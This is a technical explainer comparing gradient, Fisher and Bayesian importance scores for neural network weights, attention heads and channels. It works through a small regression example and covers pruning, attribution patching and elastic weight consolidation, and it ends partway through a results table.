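# Gradient, Fisher and Bayesian importance scores for neural network components: what each measures and where they disagree

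## What an importance score estimates, with four weights worked by hand

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Each weight multiplies a quantity inside the network, which adds up the products and passes the results to the next stage. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over a dataset. The trained network may have a few thousand weights or hundreds of billions, and training leaves no record of which ones the network doesn't need.

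An importance score estimates how much a trained network depends on one of its parts. The part can be a single weight, but often it is a component, which is a set of weights scored as one unit, such as a layer or an attention head. Attention heads are the many parallel units that a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other. Engineers use importance scores for pruning, which means deleting the least important weights to make the network smaller and faster. Researchers also use them to protect important weights while training a network on a second task.

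The simplest way to find out whether a network relies on a weight or component is ablation, which means setting it to zero, or replacing its output with its average output, and measuring the change in the loss with everything else left alone. Around 1990, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a weight's "saliency" as this change, but they judged it far too laborious to measure directly. Their network for reading handwritten digits had 2,578 adjustable weights, so testing each weight would have taken 2,578 separate evaluations, and testing every pair would have taken more than three million.

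Many scores therefore use derivatives of the loss to predict the result of an ablation without running it. Some instead estimate properties such as how finely tuned a weight is or how well the data determine it, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between scores.

### The loss near the trained weights

Write $L$ for the loss and $w_i$ for weight number $i$. The gradient is the list of slopes $g_i = \partial L/\partial w_i$, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives $H_{ij}$. Its diagonal entries $H_{ii}$ give the curvature along single weights. An off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ gives the change in the slope for weight $i$ when weight $j$ moves. If every weight moves by some amount $\delta_i$, a Taylor expansion to second order gives the change in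 the loss:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Removing weight $i$ alone means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$ and every other $\delta$ to zero. The cross terms drop out, leaving $-g_i w_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$.

Gradient scores use the first sum. The simplest is the mean absolute gradient, which averages the size of the slope, $|g_i|$, over examples or small batches. It ignores the weight's distance from zero. Weight times gradient, $g_i w_i$, includes that distance and so estimates, to first order, how much removing the weight changes the loss. Its users generally take the absolute value or the square. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, chose the square because removing some parts of a network lowers the loss, and they did not want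 to assume that every contribution is positive. As a result, a part that does harm can score as high as one that helps.

Training pushes the average slope towards zero, and at an exact minimum the first sum is zero, which leaves the curvature. Le Cun and colleagues scored each weight by $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$, half the curvature times the squared weight. We call this score diagonal Hessian saliency in this section.

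The formula depends on three assumptions. The diagonal approximation discards the cross terms, the extremal approximation assumes the average slope is zero, and the quadratic approximation ignores terms beyond second order.

None of these is safe in general. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that slopes of exactly zero are rare in trained image networks, and that keeping the first-order term improved pruning significantly. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the curvature must also stay constant between the trained value and zero, which is a strong assumption when the weight is large.

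Fisher scores start from the network as a probability model, one that assigns a probability $p(y|x,w)$ to each possible output $y$ for an input $x$. The diagonal Fisher information of a weight is

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x,w)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x,w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The outer average is over inputs and the inner one is over outputs drawn from the model, though in practice people often approximate one or both. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes the result as a measure of how much the network's output would change under a small change in the weight. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.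 If one weight changes by $\delta$, the divergence between the old and new predictions is $\tfrac12 F_{ii}\delta^2$ to leading order. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answers and the model's probabilities match the data, $F_{ii}$ equals $H_{ii}$, so Fisher information can replace the curvature in the second sum.

Used alone as a score, though, $F_{ii}$ measures curvature and omits the squared weight. It can therefore give a high score to a weight with high curvature and negligible size, which protects it from pruning even though, as Berman and colleagues observe, it is already close to zero. They propose the Fisher distance, which in its simplest form is $|w_i|\sqrt{F_{ii}}$. Half its square is the saliency from *Optimal Brain Damage*, with Fisher information in place of the Hessian.

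Bayesian scores replace the single trained value of a weight with a posterior, the probability distribution over its values given the data and a prior (the assumptions made before seeing the data). Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, ranked weights for removal by the signal-to-noise ratio $|\mu_i|/\sigma_i$, the absolute posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, still use the same formula. Curvature affects the score through $\sigma_i$. Where the loss rises steeply on both sides of a value, nearby values fit the data much worse, so the posterior is narrow. A full posterior also includes the cross terms, because a weight can vary more if changes in other weights can compensate. Approximations that need less compute often omit these terms.

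### Four weights in a linear regression

A linear regression is about the smallest model in which all these scores have exact values. Let the output be $w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_C x_C + w_D x_D$, and let the target be that same sum plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. All inputs have mean 0. Weight A is 0.1, and its input has variance 100. Weight B is 3, and its input has variance 1. Weights C and D are both 1, and their inputs each have variance 4. These two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, so their average product is $0.99 \times 4 = 3.96$. No other pair of inputs is correlated.

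The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the data. Up to a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the target under unit Gaussian noise. At the right weights only the noise is left, so the loss is 0.5. Because the loss is quadratic in the weights, the second-order expansion is exact, and any disagreement between the scores comes from what they measure.

The gradient for weight $i$ on one example is $-r x_i$, where $r$ is the error, target minus output. At the optimum $r$ is noise unrelated to the inputs, so the gradient averages to zero for all four weights. Weight times average gradient is also zero, so neither score can rank the weights. The mean absolute gradient stays above zero because it drops the sign before averaging. If the inputs are normally distributed, it is about 0.64 times the standard deviation of the input, which gives 6.4 for A, 0.64 for B, and 1.3 for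 C and D.

The Fisher information averages the square of the same slope. For each weight, this average is a factor of 1 from the noise times the variance of the input, which gives 100, 1, 4 and 4. The second derivative of the loss is the average of $x_i^2$, so the diagonal of the Hessian holds the same four numbers. The Fisher information therefore ranks A first by a wide margin and B last.

The score for removing a weight also depends on the weight's size. It is half the curvature times the squared weight, which gives $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ for A, $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 9 = 4.5$ for B, and $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 1 = 2$ for each of C and D. B now ranks first and A last.

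For the signal-to-noise ratio, suppose there are $n$ examples and a flat prior, which favours no value over another. The posterior is then Gaussian, and each weight's variance is the reciprocal of $n$ times the curvature that remains when the other weights are free to readjust. No other weight can compensate for a change in A or B, so the curvatures of A and B stay at 100 and 1. Their standard deviations are $0.1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, and their ratios are $\sqrt n$ and $3\sqrt n$.

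C is different because a change in D can offset a change in C. If C rises by one unit and D moves by $u$, the loss goes up by $\tfrac12(4 + 2\times 3.96\,u + 4u^2)$. This is smallest at $u=-0.99$, where it equals $\tfrac12 \times 0.0796$, so the curvature falls from 4 to 0.0796. The standard deviation is then $3.54/\sqrt n$ and the ratio is $0.28\sqrt n$ for both C and D. B ranks first again, but A is now second, and C and D are last.

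| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of its input | 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 6.4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Diagonal Fisher information | 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fisher distance | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of removing it alone | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost after the others refit | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio over $\sqrt n$ | 1 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

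A ranks first by Fisher information partly because of the units of its input. If we record that input in units ten times as large, its variance falls from 100 to 1, the weight rises from 0.1 to 1, and the model's predictions stay the same. A's Fisher information drops from 100 to 1, but removing A still raises the loss by 0.5, and its signal-to-noise ratio is still $\sqrt n$.

The two kinds of ablation agree here only because the inputs average zero. If A's input had a mean of 50, setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times (100 + 2500) = 13$, while replacing the weight's contribution with its average would still raise it by 0.5. The other 12.5 comes from removing a constant offset that carries no information about the input.

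### Removing C and D

Removing C and D together raises the loss by $\tfrac12(4 + 4 + 2\times 3.96) = 7.96$. The two single removals add up to 4, and the other 3.96 is the cross term. It arises because the two inputs are nearly copies of each other, so removing both weights takes away about twice the contribution of one, which raises the squared error about four times as much.

Removing C alone and then refitting D raises the loss by only 0.04, because D moves from 1 to 1.99 and makes up for nearly all of C's contribution. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derived the general formula for this increase, $w_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$, where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the full Hessian. For C, the diagonal entry of $H^{-1}$ is 12.56, which gives $1/(2\times 12.56)$, or 0.04. Removing D after the refit would raise the loss by 7.92, much more than before the refit,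 so a ranking made before any deletion can be badly wrong after the first one.

Hassibi and Stork found strong cross terms in every network they examined. In one test, they used a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or (answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on). The smallest weight, the weight with the lowest diagonal saliency and the weight selected for deletion by their own formula were three different weights. Only deleting the last of these left a network that could still solve the problem. After either of the other deletions, no amount of further training brought the error back to zero. Adapting the remaining weights can reduce the error a removal causes, but it doesn't reliably repair a bad removal.

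The four weights show that "importance" can mean different things. It can mean sensitivity to a small change, which Fisher information and the mean absolute gradient measure. Shifting A by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same shift in B raises it by only 0.005. Importance can also mean the increase in loss when a weight is removed, which is largest for B. Weight times gradient and diagonal Hessian saliency are both meant to estimate this increase, but weight times gradient is zero at an exact optimum if the gradients are averaged before multiplying. A third meaning is the increase in loss that remains after the rest of the model adapts to the removal, which is tiny for C or D if only one of them is removed.

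The fourth quantity is certainty about the weight's value, and it is closer to the third than one might expect. In this regression, half the square of the last row of the table gives exactly the row above it, so the two rank the weights in the same order. They differ in how they respond to the amount of data. With 10 examples, C has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.9 and is hard to distinguish from zero. With 10,000 examples, the ratio is 28 and C is clearly nonzero, yet dropping it and refitting D still raises the loss by only 0.04. The shared order also depends on having the full posterior. An approximation that treats the weights as independent would give C a ratio of $2\sqrt n$ and rank the weights as single removals do.

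Large language models do some of this adapting without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual heads across the full range of pretraining text and found the repair imperfect and noisy. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), this repair can make ablation underestimate a component and misattribute what it did. Ablation is still the usual reference for judging a score, and probably the best available, but in these models it measures something between the performance lost with everything else fixed and the performance lost after adaptation. A score that ranks a head high when ablation ranks it low is therefore not necessarily wrong.

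### From weights to components

A component's score usually comes from the scores of its weights, which are commonly combined by taking their sum, mean or maximum. *NIRVANA* (2025), a pruning method for language models, sums the absolute value of weight times gradient over all the weights of an attention head. *LLM-Pruner* (2023) offers the sum, the product and the maximum, as well as the option to use only the last structure in a group, on the grounds that deleting it erases everything the group has computed.

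Choosing the sum, mean or maximum of the weights' scores can reverse the ranking of two components. Suppose one component consists of A and 99 weights with no Fisher information, and another consists of C and D. The first ranks higher by sum (100 against 8) and by maximum (100 against 4), but the second ranks higher by mean (4 against 1). A sum tends to be higher for large components, a mean is lowered by weights with little or no Fisher information, and a maximum doesn't reflect how many weights score highly.

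None of the three includes the cross terms. Removing C or D alone raises the loss by 2, so the separate increases sum to 4, about half the true joint increase of 7.96. The sum can also be too high. If D is −1 instead of 1, the two contributions nearly cancel. Removing either weight alone still raises the loss by 2, but removing both raises it by only $\tfrac12(4+4-7.92) = 0.04$, a hundredth of the sum. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) handles weights that cancel in this way by searching for sets of weights whose joint removal does little harm.

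First derivatives provide some of the missing information. If a component's output is scaled by a multiplier fixed at 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier is the signed sum of weight times gradient over the weights that produce the output. For C and D in the original example, this slope is $-r(x_C+x_D)$ on each data point. Its square averages 15.92, and half of that is 7.96, the correct increase in loss from removing both weights. Squaring each weight's term before adding gives an average of 8, and therefore the incorrect estimate of 4.

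The order of operations matters, however, because averaging the slope over the data before squaring it gives zero. Molchanov and colleagues had a similar problem when they squared gradients already averaged over batches. For large groups of weights, the square of the sum correlated very poorly with the actual effect of removal. They attributed this to average gradients tending towards zero at the end of training. For groups of weights without such a multiplier, they added up the separate squares.

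Cross terms matter more as more weights are deleted. Le Cun and colleagues compared the sum of their saliencies with the measured loss as they deleted weights from the digit network. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or about 30% of the weights, and then diverged, partly because cross terms grow with the number of deletions and partly because later deletions reached larger weights, where a quadratic formula no longer holds. Much heavier pruning is now common. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that performance drops drastically when first-order scores are used at very high sparsity, where only a small fraction of the weights remain. Networks pruned by those scores rarely did better than simple baselines such as deleting the smallest weights, even on the quantity that the scores approximate.

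## Attention heads in translation models and BERT: gradient scores against removal

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, represents a text as a list of vectors, one per word or word fragment. An attention head moves information between positions in that list. For each position, it compares a query vector with the key vector of each available position to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs.

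Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, examined how many of these heads a trained model needs. They put a gate on each head, which is a multiplier $\xi_h$ on its output. If $A_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$, the layer's output becomes $\sum_h \xi_h A_h(x)$. Every gate equals 1 in the ordinary model, and setting a gate to 0 removes its head. The importance score is the absolute derivative of the loss with respect to the gate, averaged over examples:

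$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|A_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial A_h(x)}\right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, because raising the gate by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon A_h(x)$ to the layer's output. If a head outputs $(2, -1)$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is $(0.1, 0.3)$, the gate derivative is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. Removal moves the gate from 1 to 0, so to first order it raises the loss by 0.1. The score has the same form as weight times gradient, with the head's output in place of the weight. One forward and one backward pass per example give the derivative for every head.

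### The 2019 pruning experiments

Michel and colleagues tested two models. One translated English into French and used three kinds of attention, within the source sentence (encoder), within the translation so far (decoder), and from the translation back to the source (encoder-decoder). Each kind had 6 layers of 16 heads, for 288 heads in all. With all its heads, the model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. The other was BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

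Removing a single head usually had little effect. Of the 96 encoder heads in the translation model, only 8 changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. Most layers still worked with only their single best head. The main exception was the last encoder-decoder layer, where keeping only one head lowered BLEU by more than 13.5 points.

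They then removed heads from the whole model in order of increasing $I_h$, 10% of the total at a time. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably, and after that it fell sharply. The translation model depended most on its encoder-decoder heads. Removing more than 60% of them ruined the translations, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of its encoder self-attention heads, or only 20% of its decoder self-attention heads.

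Removing heads in gradient order also worked better than removing them in the order given by the single-head ablations. Most of the measured changes in BLEU were too small to distinguish from chance, so the ablation order was probably largely noise. BLEU and accuracy are also coarser than the loss, which changes on every example. The result therefore doesn't show that gradients predict the effect of removing a head better than a direct test does. Neither order accounts for how heads interact when many are removed.

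### Channels in image networks

Pruning results are only an indirect test of a score. In the same year, Molchanov and colleagues compared scores directly with the effect of removal in image networks, where the counterpart of a head is a channel, the output of one filter across the whole image. They put a gate on each channel, squared the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate, and then removed channels one at a time to measure the true change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the measured change, where 1 means identical order.

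| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gate derivative | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Size of the weights | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Older Taylor score on layer outputs | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |

The last row comes from the method in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). Michel and colleagues describe their own score as equivalent to it. The older method rescales scores within each layer, and Molchanov and colleagues say it fails in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer. Transformers have skip connections throughout, and Michel and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling, so their ranking is probably less reliable for comparing heads in different layers than heads in the same layer.

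The correlation also depends heavily on where the gate is placed. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, moving the gate from just after a batch-normalization step to just before it cut the correlation for one set of channels from 0.955 to 0.275. This is probably because batch normalization divides each channel by its own standard deviation. Doubling or halving the channel beforehand therefore barely changes the output, so the slope at the gate is close to zero, but setting the gate to 0 still removes the channel.

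Scores also go out of date as pruning proceeds. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 channels from ResNet-101 in one step, the error after further training was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed channels in small batches and recomputed the scores each time.

A good estimate of the immediate effect of removing a component may not help much if the network is then retrained. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the first-order scores of the pruned parameters with test accuracy after retraining and found a rank correlation of 0.046, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those scores don't account for how the rest of the network adapts during retraining.

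### Saturation

Softmax becomes flat when one score is far above the others, and a gradient taken there can badly underestimate how much removing a head would raise the loss. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two words, and an earlier head supplies all of the first word's 8-point score advantage. The attention weight on the first word is then $1/(1+e^{-8}) = 0.99966$, which leaves 0.00034 for the second. Let the loss be 3 times the weight on the second word.

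The derivative of the loss with respect to the earlier head's gate has size $3 \times 8 \times 0.99966 \times 0.00034$, or about 0.008, which is the predicted increase in loss from removing the head. Actual removal makes the two scores equal, which splits the attention evenly and raises the loss to 1.5, almost 190 times the predicted increase. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.04, because the curvature is also tiny at that point. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.00034 this is 8, the same as the advantage that the earlier head supplied.

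Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the derivative over the path from the intact model to the changed one. In the example, the derivative at ten evenly spaced gate values from 0.05 to 0.95 averages 1.50 in size, which matches the true effect of removal. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied this to the connections between parts of a language model, taking gradients at blends of two inputs.

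Gradients can also overestimate importance. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an input $X = 3$ that affects both the query, $4X = 12$, and the key, $5X = 15$. Setting $X$ to zero reduces their product from 180 to 0, but the gradient estimate of this effect is 360, because it counts the paths through the query and the key separately, at 180 each.

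### Cancellation

Suppose a head's gate derivative is −1 on half of the examples and +1 on the other half. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives 0. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value first, which gives 1, and found this order crucial. To first order, removing the head raises the loss by 1 on half of the examples and lowers it by 1 on the rest, so the average loss doesn't change, as the score of 0 correctly predicts. The score of 1 estimates the average size of the change in loss on individual examples.

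Cancellation can also happen within a single example, where it makes the estimate wrong. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the true total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, giving −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. The paper's remedy is to block the gradient through one later layer at a time, take the absolute value of each estimate and average them, which needs one backward pass per layer. This helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the near-cancellations tend to be specific to a prompt.

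### Backup heads

Some of the self-repair that follows an ablation appears to come from individual heads. *The Hydra Effect* recounts that researchers studying the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small called these backup heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives an example in which a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3.

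The gradient in this case depends on how the later components respond. If they respond only once the head is almost fully removed, a tiny change in its gate won't trigger a response, so the derivative is 0.5, two and a half times the measured effect of removal. If they respond in proportion to the change, the derivative includes their response and equals 0.2, matching the effect of removal.

Recent evidence favours the proportional response. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested four language models on true-or-false statements, gradually weakening and then reversing the signal from the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly linearly, as did seven of the ten heads the method could reach in GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying names. All seven heads already opposed the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal ended that opposition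 rather than triggering a new response. Where this holds, gradients and removal should roughly agree, and both will understate the head's direct contribution.

Edin and colleagues found a similar effect inside single heads. Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so that its output is 1. If $s_j$ is the weight on word $j$ and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the word's score is

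$$s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

For the first word this is $0.5 \times [0.5 \times (1-1) + 0 \times (1-0)] = 0$. Removing the first word's score also has no effect, because softmax shifts its weight to the second word, which has the same value. Only removing both scores brings the output to 0. The two near-identical inputs in the regression pose the same difficulty, except that here even the first removal changes nothing.

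### Attribution patching

Researchers also use this kind of estimate to find the components behind a particular behaviour, such as recalling a fact. The reference method is activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and measures the change in the model's answer. Attribution patching estimates the change from a gradient:

$$(a'-a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

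Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's outputs on the original and contrasting prompts, and $M$ is a measure of the answer, such as the log-probability of the correct word. If $a'$ is zero, this expression is the gate derivative with its sign reversed.

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component it tests. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every position with two forward passes and one backward pass. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, it found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried. They recommend using it to rank components and then running activation patching on the top-ranked ones. This weeds out components whose estimates are too large, but it can miss those whose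 estimates are too small. For queries and keys, they reduce the misses by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. The rank correlation with actual patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, by a stricter measure than the one in the table above. One task was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. On this task, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

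Zhang and Wang add the second-order Taylor term and recompute it at several steps along the path. With five steps, the error on GPT-2's name task fell from 18% to 3%, about the same as with integrated gradients. A single step can overshoot, and in Pythia-410M it raised the error on the same task from 22% to 47%. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, five steps only reduced the error from 52% to 41%, the same level integrated gradients reached. It isn't obvious why the error stayed that high, since averaging over the path should become exact with enough steps.

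Edin and colleagues changed the gradient so that it approximates the effect of removing several interacting components together. Their method achieved the best results on a benchmark for finding circuits, the sets of components that jointly produce a behaviour. But in Zhang and Wang's tests it was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because Zhang and Wang compared the scores with the effect of patching one component at a time, which the method isn't designed to estimate.

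Other recent comparisons range from close agreement to none. For the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between estimated and measured effects. The two rankings shared 19 of their top 20 heads, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. In π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.09). *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, went back to patching heads directly because gradient approximations didn't identify circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour.

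More elaborate gradient methods don't always help either. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared integrated gradients with a newer variant designed to reduce the remaining saturation. Integrated gradients gave better circuits on both tasks tested.

Measuring some of the errors can improve the estimates with less computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts. They used exact patching on some heads for a few prompts, then used the average error to correct the estimates on new prompts. For factual recall in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. On the name task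 in one of the models, it raised the error by 52%, probably because they chose which heads to measure by the size of the estimate, which made the sample unrepresentative.

### Head pruning since 2025

The 2019 score is still used for pruning. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) adds the curvature term for cases where the gradient is zero on every example. If the curvature is also the same in every direction, the increase in loss from removing a head is proportional to the average squared size of its output. This average is the head-level counterpart of the squared weight in *Optimal Brain Damage*.

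*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) recomputes the head scores after each removal. Its score multiplies the sizes of the gradients for a head's query, key and value weights but leaves out the size of the weights, so it measures sensitivity and doesn't estimate the effect of removing the head. With about 20% of its heads left, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08%. This was better than removing heads at random or by attention entropy, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of recomputing from that of the score.

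For models that reason at length before answering, *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each head in turn and measures the rise in loss directly instead of estimating it from gradients. This is practical for heads but not for individual weights, which are too numerous. Masking a head occasionally caused a huge loss on a few examples, so the method takes the median over several runs. Without steps like this, the ranking was less stable and the pruning worse.

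## Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10: one Fisher score computed five ways

A network that has learned one task usually gets much worse at it while training on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses Fisher information to set how strongly each weight is held near its trained value during later training. EWC doesn't remove weights as pruning does, so its score must estimate the harm from moving a weight slightly from its trained value, regardless of how far that value is from zero.

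Let $w_i^*$ be the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, $F_{ii}$ its Fisher information on the old data, and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the new task. EWC minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the four-weight regression, with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for moving A or B is exactly the amount by which the old loss rises.

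The penalty uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it is inaccurate when C and D change together. Raising C by 0.1 and lowering D by 0.1 increases the old loss by only 0.0004, because the two inputs are nearly identical, but the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is also 0.04 when both are raised by 0.1, which increases the old loss by 0.08. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) recovers some of the cross terms for image generators by approximating the full matrix with a single direction.

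EWC also has a Bayesian reading. The posterior after both tasks is proportional to the probability of the new data times the posterior from the old task, which acts as the prior. EWC replaces this old posterior with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights (Bayesian pruning uses the same device). With $n_{\text{old}}$ old examples and a flat initial prior, this gives

$$-\log p(w\mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2 + \text{constant}$$

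Dividing through by the number of new examples turns the new task's term into an average loss and gives $\lambda = n_{\text{old}}/n_{\text{new}}$. In practice people tune $\lambda$, and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) describes EWC as highly sensitive to its value. This may be partly because different implementations can produce very different values for "the Fisher information".

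### The five computations

The 2017 paper didn't explain how to compute $F_{ii}$ and came with no official code. Van de Ven found that later papers used several methods and rarely described them, then compared five of these methods.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a two-class network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, and one of its weights has an input of 1 and feeds directly into the class 1 logit. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to this weight is 0.01 if the label is class 1 and −0.99 if it is class 2.

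The exact method squares the derivative for every possible label and weights each square by the model's own probability for that label. This gives $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9801 = 0.0099$. It needs one gradient per class for each example, which takes a lot of compute when there are many classes. A faster version does the same calculation on only 500 randomly chosen training examples.

Another way to save time is to draw one label per example from the model's probabilities. In the example, a draw gives 0.0001 with 99% probability and 0.9801 with 1% probability. Draws average to the exact value, although no single draw equals it. The empirical Fisher uses the label in the data instead. If that label is class 1, the result is 0.0001, which is 1/99 of the exact value.

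The batched method also uses the labels in the data, but it combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. Gradients of opposite sign can then cancel, as they can for attention heads. For example, squaring +1 and −1 separately and then averaging gives 1, but averaging them before squaring gives 0. Van de Ven suspects that the method is popular because the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, return only the combined gradient of a batch. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched method, so it is probably the most common version of EWC in the literature.

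Complete cancellation is an extreme case. If the gradients in a batch of $b$ examples are independent and average zero, the square of their mean is about $1/b$ of the mean of their squares. The batched score is then too small by the same factor for every weight, and a larger $\lambda$ corrects it. When some weights have a nonzero average gradient, the factor differs between weights and no single $\lambda$ can correct it.

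### Accuracy with each version

Van de Ven tested the five versions on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). He split each dataset into five tasks of two classes and trained a network on the tasks in turn. Each task had its own output layer, so the network did not have to identify which task an image came from. He used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for MNIST and a reduced ResNet-18 without pretraining for CIFAR-10.

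The table gives the final network's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five tasks, at the best $\lambda$ for each version. The figures are means over 30 random seeds with their standard errors.

| Fisher computation | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
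| Sampled labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
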